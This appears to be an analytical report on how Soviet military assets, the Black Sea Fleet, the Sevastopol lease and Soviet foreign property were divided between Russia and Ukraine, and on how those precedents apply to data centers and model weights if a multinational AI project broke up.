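Ukraine must have had more than 1,060 cruise missiles, because it destroyed 483 and transferred 581 or 582 to Russia, depending on the source. The number was uncertain in the early 1990s, and the low estimates of about 600 were wrong. Russia received about four times as many missiles as the 11 bombers could carry at once, since their full load was only 144.

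In July 2000 the Russian news agency Interfax reported talks on a further ten bombers. Ukraine denied this and said it had made a political decision to scrap them. American officials had reminded Kyiv that aid for the scrapping would stop if the aircraft went to Russia. Russia's strategic bomber force had shrunk from 94 aircraft in 1994 to 73 in July 1999, according to NTI, and rose to 85 in 2000 with the 11 bought from Ukraine and one new Tu-160.

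### Their use against Ukraine since 2022

Russia has fired some of the missiles back at Ukraine. Schemes, an investigative team at RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, found the 1999 agreement in an archive along with a list of serial numbers. RFE/RL's *Revealed* reports that numbers on missiles that hit Ukraine matched the list. The journalists identified at least a dozen Kh-55s this way, according to LB.ua (2023). Ukrainian air defenses shot some of them down, and others struck residential buildings. Militarnyi's *Russia shells Ukraine with cruise missiles handed over by Kyiv to Moscow* reports that one hit a house in the Kyiv region and injured a child.

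Matching serial numbers are strong evidence that Russia used missiles from the transfer, but a dozen matches from a list of 575 don't show how many it used.

The evidence on the bombers is less direct. Schemes traced ten of the eleven aircraft by comparing old serial numbers in archives and aviation registries. Russia had renamed several Tu-160s, including number 10 from Pryluky, which became the *Nikolai Kuznetsov*. At least six of the eight Tu-160s were still operational in late 2024. The journalists also identified pilots, including one from the 22nd Aviation Division. Ukraine's military intelligence holds that division responsible for many deaths. The division probably launched the missile that killed an RFE/RL journalist in Kyiv in April 2022.

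Trench Art, a military newsletter, disagrees about the Tu-160s. It found little evidence that they had played a significant part in the war before June 2025, when two took off from Belaya in Siberia and launched Kh-101 cruise missiles over the Caspian Sea. It calls this the first confirmed Tu-160 raid. The two Tu-160s and five Tu-95s fired 36 missiles at Ukrainian cities. The disagreement is partly about what counts as confirmation, because an aircraft can be in service with a known crew even if no one outside Russia can link it to a particular launch.

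Five days before that raid, Ukraine had attacked the bomber bases with drones. OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) reports that the attack destroyed four fully operational Tu-95MSs at Olenya and other aircraft, in varying condition, at Belaya. It expects little effect on Russian raids, because Russia can still fly dozens of bombers and usually uses between a few and a dozen in each raid.

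Many Ukrainians now see the sale as a terrible mistake, but in 1999 START required Ukraine to dispose of these aircraft by December 2001, and the alternative was to scrap them. Scrapping them would have kept them from Russia but cost Ukraine $285 million in debt relief. The United States seems to have seen the benefit of keeping the aircraft from Russia more clearly than Ukraine did, since it opposed the sale of the next ten.

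### Whose ships, and whose harbor

The Black Sea Fleet had its main base at Sevastopol in Crimea. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, when the border between them was only administrative. Counts of the fleet ranged from 300 to 635 vessels and from 47,000 to 70,000 sailors, and the negotiators took a complete inventory only late in the talks, according to Felgenhauer's (1999) case study of the negotiations, *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords*.

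In January 1992 Ukrainian ministers claimed the whole Black Sea Fleet except the ships that carried nuclear weapons. Russia insisted that the entire fleet was a nuclear force, which would have kept it under the joint CIS command and in practice under Moscow. As with the Su-24Ms, the dispute over ownership became a dispute over what counted as "strategic".

In April the two presidents issued rival decrees. Kravchuk announced a Ukrainian navy based in Crimea, and Yeltsin ordered the fleet to raise the Russian naval flag. Rumors spread that Ukrainian militia were coming to seize the bases, and Russian commanders sent military police with armored vehicles into the streets of Sevastopol. The presidents suspended both decrees after two telephone calls.

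Sailors, like airmen, could choose a side and take their equipment with them. On 21 July a frigate left an exercise off Crimea, raised the Ukrainian flag and headed for Odesa, about 130 miles away. Ships and planes caught up with it but did not stop it, and the authorities in Odesa put the crew under their protection. The fleet's commander, Admiral Igor Kasatonov, accused Ukraine of piracy. Five months earlier, Ukraine had called a similar defection to Russia a "hijacking".

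Russia offered to divide the ships 80:20 in its own favor, and then 60:40. Ukraine rejected both and maintained that everything on its territory belonged to it. A series of agreements followed, none of which lasted:

| Agreement | Main terms | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yalta, August 1992 | Both presidents control the fleet until 1995 and appoint its commanders together | Each side accused the other of violations |
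| June 1993 | Division to start in September and finish by 1995 | The military in both countries opposed it |
| Massandra, September 1993 | Russia buys Ukraine's share by canceling debt | Ukraine's defense minister disclaimed responsibility for defending the south |
| November 1995 | Ukraine gets 150 of the fleet's installations | The two sides still disagreed about bases |
| February 1996 | A further deal on the division | Russia's defense minister stopped the division two months later |

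The February 1996 deal collapsed because the two governments could not agree on where the Russian fleet would be based, according to FAS. Felgenhauer thinks the ships were never the main issue. The newest was reportedly 17 years old by 1995, and Ukraine could not afford to maintain even a fraction of them. Russia wanted a harbor to support a naval presence near Turkey and the Caucasus, while Ukraine wanted Russia to accept that the harbor was Ukrainian.

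### The agreements of 1997

The two prime ministers, Viktor Chernomyrdin and Pavlo Lazarenko, signed three agreements in Kyiv on 28 May 1997. The first divided the fleet, the second set the legal status of Russia's part of it in Ukraine, and the third settled the related payments between the two countries.

Russia and Ukraine each formally received half of the Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine then sold most of its half to Russia, leaving Russia with 82 percent and Ukraine with 18 (Cooley and Dubovyk, *Will Sevastopol Survive?*, 2008). Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian naval analyst, puts the sale at 117 warships and patrol boats. At the agreed price of $521 million, they cost an average of about $4.5 million each, which is consistent with their age. Ukraine also received 12 aircraft, 30 naval helicopters and some 227 coastal facilities, about a quarter of the total.

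Neither country paid the other in cash. The published text of the financial agreement subtracts what Russia owed from Ukraine's debt to Russia on state loans.

| Item | Amount, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's debt on 28 May 1997 | 3,074.0 |
| Ships that Ukraine ceded to Russia | −521.1 |
| Half the value of ships removed from the fleet since August 1992 | −5.4 |
| Compensation for nuclear material | −200.0 |
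| Debt left for the rent to pay off | 2,347.5 |
| Rent over 20 years, at 97.75 a year | 1,955.0 |

Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Parliament Ratifies Black Sea Fleet Agreements* treats the $200 million as payment for ships too, but in the 1997 text it is payment for fissile material under a separate agreement. Felgenhauer connects it with the tactical warheads Ukraine gave up in 1992. If that is right, it is at most half of the $400–520 million that Russia and Ukraine agreed on for those warheads in 1994, and the 1997 text does not explain the difference.

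Russia rented land, shore facilities and bays for 20 years. The lease would renew itself for five years at a time unless one side gave a year's notice. Russia had exclusive use of the most important berths in Sevastopol, Ukraine kept Balaklava, and they shared Streletska Bay. The agreements also limited the Russian force:

- It could have no nuclear weapons in Ukraine.
- Its marines could have at most 132 armored vehicles and 24 artillery pieces.
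- It could keep no more than 22 land-based combat aircraft there.
- Its units had to respect Ukrainian sovereignty and stay out of the country's internal affairs.
- They had to clear movements outside their bases with the Ukrainian authorities.

The fleet reportedly moved its nuclear warheads from Crimea to the nearby Russian port of Novorossiysk (Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Naval Force Levels in Ukraine Codified*). Ukraine could not veto the fleet's missions. In August 2008, ships from Sevastopol took part in Russia's war against Georgia. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yushchenko, said the country might stop them from returning, but it had neither the legal right nor the strength to do so.

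By agreeing to rent its base in Sevastopol from Ukraine, Russia accepted that the city was Ukrainian, which mattered more to Ukraine than ships. The friendship treaty signed three days later also recognized the existing border, and the upper house of the Russian parliament made that treaty conditional on Ukraine's ratification of the fleet agreements. Ukraine's parliament approved the agreements in March 1999 by 250 votes to 63. Some deputies had planned to challenge them under the constitution, which bans foreign bases but allows temporary leases of existing ones.

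The rent was a little below the $115 million a year that Russia pays for Baikonur. Ukrainian critics argued that the land in Sevastopol was worth billions. City officials complained that they saw little benefit, since the rent only reduced a central government debt. Cooley and Dubovyk think the arrangement weakened Russia's position too, because Russia was paying nearly $100 million a year without winning much local goodwill.

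### A longer lease for cheaper gas

The lease was due to expire in 2017. Yushchenko proposed paying off Ukraine's remaining debt, so that Russia would have to pay the rent in cash, and then raising the rent. Russian officials replied that the rent could not exceed $97.75 million, however it was paid. Cooley and Dubovyk expected Ukraine's position to improve as the expiry date approached, because neither Novorossiysk nor a port in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia was a good substitute for Sevastopol.

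Under Yushchenko's successor, Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's parliament ratified a 25-year extension of the fleet's lease in April 2010, from 2017 to 2042. Russia would pay $100 million a year from 2017, and Ukraine would also get cheaper gas immediately, according to the Verkhovna Rada (2010).

The gas discount was worth far more to Ukraine than the rent. Russia cut its export duty, at a cost to its state budget, so that Ukraine paid $100 less per thousand cubic meters. Ukraine saved $1 billion on every 10 billion cubic meters it bought, ten times the annual rent. Unusually for this kind of bargain, Russia began giving the discount seven years before the extra lease term began. Ukraine would therefore already have received the benefit if the deal went wrong, a protection it had lacked with the promises in the Budapest Memorandum.

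### Russia cancels the agreements

When Russian troops spread across Crimea in 2014, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vitaly Churkin, cited the fleet agreement. Posner, in *The 1997 Black Sea Fleet Agreement Between Russia and Ukraine*, quotes him: "we are acting within the framework of that agreement." The agreement does not support this claim, because although it let Russia keep troops in Crimea, they had to clear movements outside their bases with Ukraine, which was protesting against those movements.

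Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Ten days later a Kremlin spokesman announced that Russia would terminate both the 1997 agreement and the extension (The Moscow Times, *Russia to Abolish Black Sea Fleet Deals With Ukraine*, 2014). Russia had relied on the lease less than a month earlier, but now declared that there was nothing to lease. All 433 deputies who voted in the lower house on 31 March approved the termination (*Partition Treaty on the Status and Conditions of the Black Sea Fleet*).

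The status agreement had no clause for ending it early. Russia's decision to annul it makes sense only if Sevastopol had become Russian, which most governments reject. Ukraine lost the harbor, and the annulment also ended the gas discount that Russia had given in payment for it.

Ukraine's finance ministry said that $605.86 million of the old loans remained on its books and could not be repaid, because the rent had been the only means of repayment (Interfax-Ukraine's *No instrument to repay Ukraine's debt tied to Black Sea fleet*). The difference between this and the 1997 figure of $2,347.5 million equals nearly 18 years of rent, so the two governments apparently went on deducting rent until about the end of 2014, months after Russia had declared the lease void. They first missed the settlement in early 2015.

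### A debt that any republic might have to pay

Unlike with Sevastopol, no republic could claim Soviet property abroad on the basis of location. This property included embassies, trade missions, bank holdings and loans to foreign governments. The Soviet Union also left about $80 billion of foreign debt.

Two agreements of December 1991 gave each republic the same share of Soviet assets as of Soviet debts. Russia's share was 61.34 percent and Ukraine's was 16.37 percent, according to Uvarov's *The heavy legacy of the Soviet regime*. Ukraine's share of the $80 billion debt was about $13 billion.

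Western creditors did not have to respect these shares, because the republics had accepted joint liability for the whole debt that October. This protected creditors if a republic would not or could not pay. It also put the greatest risk on Russia, the largest and most creditworthy of the republics. Uvarov writes that the others made little effort to pay but kept their right to the assets.

Russia therefore proposed the zero option, under which it would take all the debt and all the foreign property. Uvarov dates the decisive agreement to a CIS summit in Bishkek on 9 October 1992. The choice was easy for most republics because they had no money for the debt and little idea what the assets were worth.

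Ukraine held out, with some success at first. Its protests led Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg to stop transferring Soviet buildings to Russia's name, though Canada and France went ahead. The dispute also delayed Russia's talks with its creditors, at a time when Russia badly needed a settlement. But the creditors then decided to deal with Russia alone, as The Moscow Times' *Ukraine, Russia Near Debt Deal* reported. This was the turning point, because Russia could now reschedule the debt without Ukraine's signature.

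### Ukraine signs but does not ratify

On 9 December 1994 Ukraine's prime minister, Vitaly Masol, signed the zero option in Moscow. He explained that Ukraine did not have the $800 million a year it would need to service its share of the Soviet debt. "Ukraine now does not owe anybody anything through Soviet debt," he said, adding that nobody owed Ukraine anything either (The Moscow Times' *Russia, Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal*). Under a separate protocol, Ukraine was to receive buildings for its diplomats in 14 countries by June 1995.

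The agreement needed approval from Ukraine's parliament, which never gave it. In February 1997 the deputies postponed ratification, demanding that Russia first provide a full list of Soviet assets abroad with their values, disclose figures for the gold reserve and the diamond fund, and agree to free trade with Ukraine. Russia refused to supply the data.

The deputies had good reason to ask, because nobody can judge whether 16.37 percent of the assets was worth more than 16.37 percent of the debt without knowing what the assets were. UNITED24 Media's *How Russia Stole Billions From Ukraine Over 30 Years Ago* estimates them at $300–400 billion or more, against debts of $81–96 billion. On those figures, Ukraine's net share would have been roughly $35–50 billion. But the total includes money that foreign governments owed the Soviet Union, and it is unclear how much of that anyone could have collected.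 The estimate could be wrong, but Russia's secrecy makes it impossible to refute.

### Court cases and later claims

Ukraine sued in London in 2001 for the Russian trade mission's building. Observers thought Ukraine had a good chance of winning, because Russian diplomats had registered the property by claiming that all the republics had accepted the zero option. The court ruled for Russia in 2002 but barred it from disposing of the building until the two states had settled their dispute. Denmark's supreme court rejected a similar claim in March 2007. It relied on the Danish foreign ministry's recognition of Russia as the state that had taken over Soviet rights and obligations in real estate abroad.

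Ukraine did get one building, in Warsaw, apparently by occupying it rather than through the agreed shares. It had moved in before the Soviet Union formally ended and later stopped paying rent.

Russia repaid the Soviet debt to the Paris Club, the main group of creditor governments, ahead of schedule in 2006. Afterward it argued that whoever paid the debts should use the property. It made the last payment on Soviet debt in 2017, to Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2020 President Putin complained that Russia had paid $16 billion on Ukraine's behalf and still did not have all the assets registered in its name. The same year, Russia amended its constitution to describe itself as the Soviet Union's successor for property abroad.

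Uvarov argues that these payments did not bind Ukraine, because the agreement never entered into force. This seems correct on the narrow legal point, and a voluntary payment does not create a contract. But that does not entitle Ukraine to claim its share of the assets without allowing for the debts. The 1991 agreements and the 1983 Vienna Convention both link assets to debts, and Ukraine benefited from Russia's payments for more than twenty years.

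Ukraine's claims have grown since Russia attacked it. Its government set up a group on Soviet succession in August 2014, and in 2015 a deputy justice minister spoke of taking Russian assets abroad as compensation for Crimea. In July 2022 *The Times* reported that Ukraine planned to sue for 18 former Soviet properties in Britain, worth £100 million. Ukraine's ambassador in London said it would claim a third of the Soviet property abroad, twice its share under the 1991 agreement. Russia has replied, in a statement carried by NEWS.am, that the matter is "finally settled" and that the registrations are not open to revision.

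### Loyalty, location, debt and credit

The crews' loyalty mattered most in the first half of 1992, before either government had firm control of its forces. It determined which country got the six Su-24Ms and the frigate. It could not settle the rest of the division, because a crew that changed sides brought only its own aircraft or ship, without spare parts or a harbor.

Ukraine benefited most from location where Russia needed the place itself. Russia could have sailed most of its ships to Novorossiysk at any time in the 1990s, but it had no good base for them there. Ukraine kept less than a fifth of the ships, but it obtained rent and recognition of its border in return for letting Russia use the harbor at Sevastopol. The heavy bombers could use Russian airfields, so Kyiv could only withhold aircraft that were slowly becoming useless.

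Russia then paid by canceling debts that Ukraine owed it. By the figures above, the bombers, ships and rent covered about $2.5 billion of Ukraine's debt, much of it for energy. Russia was short of cash and could acquire military assets without spending any, while Ukraine could settle bills it had no money to pay by giving up equipment it could not maintain. Both governments had reason to accept this at the time, but Ukraine, the poorer state, got a lower price for what it had inherited because its debts left it in a weak bargaining position.

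Creditors effectively decided who got the Soviet property abroad. They wanted a single debtor with export earnings, and foreign ministries and courts mostly went along by recognizing Russia's title to the property. Ukraine could never enforce its agreed share of 16.37 percent against foreign banks or land registries.

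## Data centers and model weights: who would keep them if a joint project broke up

Some researchers have proposed that several countries build advanced AI together, with data centers in more than one of them. If the United States and a group of allies did this, and an ally that hosted a data center later left, that ally would probably keep the building and the power supply, and it could try to seize the chips. Whether it also kept a working AI system would depend on who had the encryption keys and whether anyone had already made a copy.

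### The buildings, the chips and the weights

An AI data center is a large building full of accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. It needs powerful cooling and often gigawatts of electricity (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). The building and its grid connection cannot be moved, but many of the chips can. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chips are small enough to smuggle, while some larger designs are much harder to steal.

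Model weights are the numbers that a system adjusts during training. The file of weights and some fairly ordinary software make up the trained system, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be copied over a 10-gigabit network link in less than half an hour. Every data center that runs the model needs the weights, so a project with sites in several countries must send them there in some form.

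### Who controls a data center on foreign soil

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* assesses a country's control of AI computing by how much of it is on the country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of them had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models.

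The host state has the most direct power. It can order a company to disclose data or change how it runs a site, and its police can enter the building. Brookings adds that relocating is expensive, so a host could use a data center as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, the analyst Sam Winter-Levy says Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to take control of the chips. The owner might then sue, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, writes that investment treaties can give a foreign company a direct claim against the host state. But such claims usually bring money, often after years, and the chips would be old by then.

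The operator's home government has a claim too, because states can regulate their own companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value, while companies from the host country operated only 11 percent by value. These shares are rough, because 36 percent of the investment had no known operator and the data end in 2024. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48 percent with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

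share within reach of US law = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The paper acknowledges that legal authority over an operator does not guarantee control of its data center. If Washington ordered an American operator to shut down a site and the host government ordered it to continue, the host would probably get its way on site. The operator's head office could still cut off whatever it ran remotely.

The United States also controls most of the chip supply. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information on chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips for foreign data centers on 16 November 2026. Sellers must check who owns or controls their customers and need new licenses for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.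 Export controls would affect a state that left a joint project mainly when it needed replacement chips, because they do not disable the chips a country already has.

Encryption can separate control of the data from control of the building. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service whose customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and can revoke access at any time. Without the keys, neither Microsoft nor a host that seized the disks could read the data. But the keys do not protect the hardware, so the host could wipe the machines and run another model, such as one whose weights Nvidia publishes.

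### Abu Dhabi and the data embassies

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in May 2025 on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The state-backed Emirati company G42 is building it and will operate it with American companies, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

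The terms give the UAE, as host, limited control of the chips. It may buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but the first export licenses covered only chips for American operators. G42 is to receive 20 percent of later shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Emirati organizations that obtain the technology must accept regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The United States calls its commitment to supply chips "ironclad" but ties it to demonstrable compliance with the security rules, according to UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

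By May 2026 the first chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. But on 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper 2026) reports that he gave no details of how the tax would work and had not yet told his own officials. Companies can also change their minds. OpenAI has shelved its Stargate data center project in Britain, a decision Meinhardt and colleagues describe as unilateral. If a tenant left after construction, the host would have a plant but few orders, much as Ukraine did with Pivdenmash.

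Some governments have tried to limit the host's power by treaty. A data embassy is a data center in one country that stores another country's data under special legal protection. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps its population and land registers there, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describes a plan to let a foreign government run a hub entirely under its own law while Saudi Arabia maintains the infrastructure. The Saudi plan goes further than the Baikonur lease, under which Russian law covers Russian staff and their families on Kazakh land.

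Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* calls the idea a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control." Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law advise governments to use binding treaties that also apply under the host country's own law. Estonia risks little because its data center in Luxembourg is a backup. A joint AI project, however, would depend on its foreign sites for everyday work, and a host could stop that work by cutting off the electricity, without touching the data.

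### What the proposals provide

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes unusually specific terms, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the project would own the models.

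The plan includes two safeguards, mainly in case the United States takes over the data centers on its soil. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and two-thirds of them, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

Forethought does not specify a method and adds the condition "if technically feasible". One standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, makes the key the constant term of a degree-five polynomial and gives each founder one point on its curve. Any six points are enough to recover the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. If one founder left with its share, the other eight could still decrypt the weights and divide a new key among themselves. If four left, the remaining five could not, unless the project had made other arrangements.

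The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat, the international organization that built and ran a global satellite network, as proof that states can jointly own an important technology. But Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, where no member could seize them, so Intelsat is a poor guide to dividing data centers on members' territory.

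*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project among allies, with a computing cluster secure enough to withstand state espionage. Members could either use the model online or receive the weights for use by licensed companies and agencies in their own countries. The table compares what would likely happen if a member left under these options and under Forethought's.

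| Custody of the weights | What the leaving state could do | What the others would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Online access only | Nothing once the project closed its account | Little, if the leaving state hosted no copy |
| A copy with a licensed organization in each state | Continue to run its copy | Losing exclusive control of the model |
| Encrypted, with key shares for the founders | Nothing alone, unless it had copied the weights during use | Losing access if too many founders left |

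*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for restricting dangerous AI, has the clearest withdrawal terms. A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it must remove its large chip clusters under the other members' oversight, and they must be able to certify that it can no longer build dangerous systems. After it leaves, they could still act against it if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build them. These terms address the right problem, but they depend on the leaving state's cooperation when it has the least reason to cooperate. The state could also easily copy model weights during the notice period.

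A state can also gain leverage from being a required member. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses keeping limits on AI in force until a global development project exists. If the project had to include a particular state, that state could prolong the limits by refusing to join. Ukraine's parliament had similar power over START, which could not enter into force without its vote.

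### How far the Soviet comparison holds

Writers on AI projects use precedents other than the Soviet breakup. Brookings compares overseas data centers with the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws lessons from the fight for sovereign oil. Among nuclear precedents, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions President Dwight Eisenhower's idea of an international bank for nuclear material, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 US-Soviet experiment in verifying limits on nuclear tests. The comparison with the division of Soviet assets is this report's own, and it is loose because the members of a joint project would still be separate states and could agree on exit terms in advance.

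The comparison works best for buildings and power supplies, which would stay where they were, as Pivdenmash and Baikonur did. But the Soviet state owned its factories and then ceased to exist, whereas a data center often belongs to a foreign company that would survive the breakup and could object. Fixed sites are also easy targets. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings.

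Encryption keys resemble Moscow's launch codes, since a state could have the weights on its territory but be unable to use them without the keys. Forethought's kill switches would give the other members something like the blocking button that Ukraine wanted and never got. But unlike a missile, which can deter an enemy even if it stays locked for years, a model is useful only while it runs, and chips normally need the weights in readable form to do their calculations. This gives a host with physical access a chance to copy them. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure at sites abroad.

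A leaving host would depend on foreign suppliers for new chips, much as Ukraine's missile factories depended on Russian engines and orders. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of software. But some members could retaliate. Forethought notes that countries in the semiconductor supply chain could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced ones. Russia and Ukraine depended on each other similarly while Ukraine serviced the SS-18s.

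The Soviet army removed many tactical warheads from the republics before they became independent. A joint project could act much faster by deleting the weights at a site before the host left, but it could delete only the copies it knew about. When Ukraine sent a warhead to Russia, Ukraine no longer had it, so Russia could match its fuel deliveries to the shipments. A state that handed back model weights could secretly keep a copy, and inspectors could hardly prove that none existed.

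On the other hand, copying makes an agreed division easier. Russia and Ukraine could not both have the same warhead, but every member of an AI project could leave with a full copy of the model. The members would then argue mainly about whether a departing state should have a copy at all, given how it might use the model or who it might share it with.

The chips would lose value quickly. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and by June 2026 *AI Sovereignty* (2026) described it as nearing the end of its life. Kazakhstan could wait years for a better deal on Baikonur because the launch site remained useful. A state that seized a data center would have to bargain quickly, because within a few years it would need new chips from the countries it had just left.
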